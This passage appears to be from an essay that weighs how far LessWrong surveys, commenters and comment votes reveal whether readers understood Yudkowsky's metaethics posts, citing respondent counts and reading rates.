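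The LessWrong surveys asked people about their own views, so they do not show how anyone classified Yudkowsky. His theory does not fit neatly into any of the five options. It resembles constructivism because it appeals to the arguments that would change a person's mind, but he denied that acts become right *because* people would accept them. Bensinger thought that different posts by Yudkowsky could be read as constructivism, substantive realism or subjectivism, and guessed that it was no coincidence that these were the three most popular answers. He may be right, but many respondents had read little of Yudkowsky's work. In 2014, 28% had read all or almost all of the Sequences, the collection of Yudkowsky's early posts, and more than half had read about half or less.

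More recent surveys are of little help, so the best figures are ten years old. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports 3,083 respondents, but *2023 survey results* (2024) reports only 186 for 2022 and 558 for 2023. *2022 Survey Results* goes straight from moral views, where 62% favoured consequentialism, to numerical questions, whereas the 2014 results went on to metaethics.

Commenters are an even narrower group. About half of the 2014 survey respondents had never commented on the site, and over a third called themselves lurkers. People who found the 2008 posts clear also had less reason than confused readers to join a thread about why nobody had understood the posts.

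Votes are no better a measure of opinion. Ishaan's comment has a score of 38 (upvotes minus downvotes), while 1,636 people took that year's survey. People may also upvote a comment because it is clear, useful or funny. gjm's description of Yudkowsky's view and nshepperd's correction of it both have a score of 17, although gjm accepted the correction and withdrew the description.

Someone in Hallquist's thread also polled readers on whether they had understood the posts on first reading. The result differed so much from what Hallquist expected that he wondered whether the complaints had come from a loud minority, and whether people who understood the posts had been more likely to vote. Another commenter pointed out that people who misunderstand something often don't know it. In the most popular reply, a commenter asked how anyone could tell that they had understood, and whether there was a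 set of problems for testing themselves.
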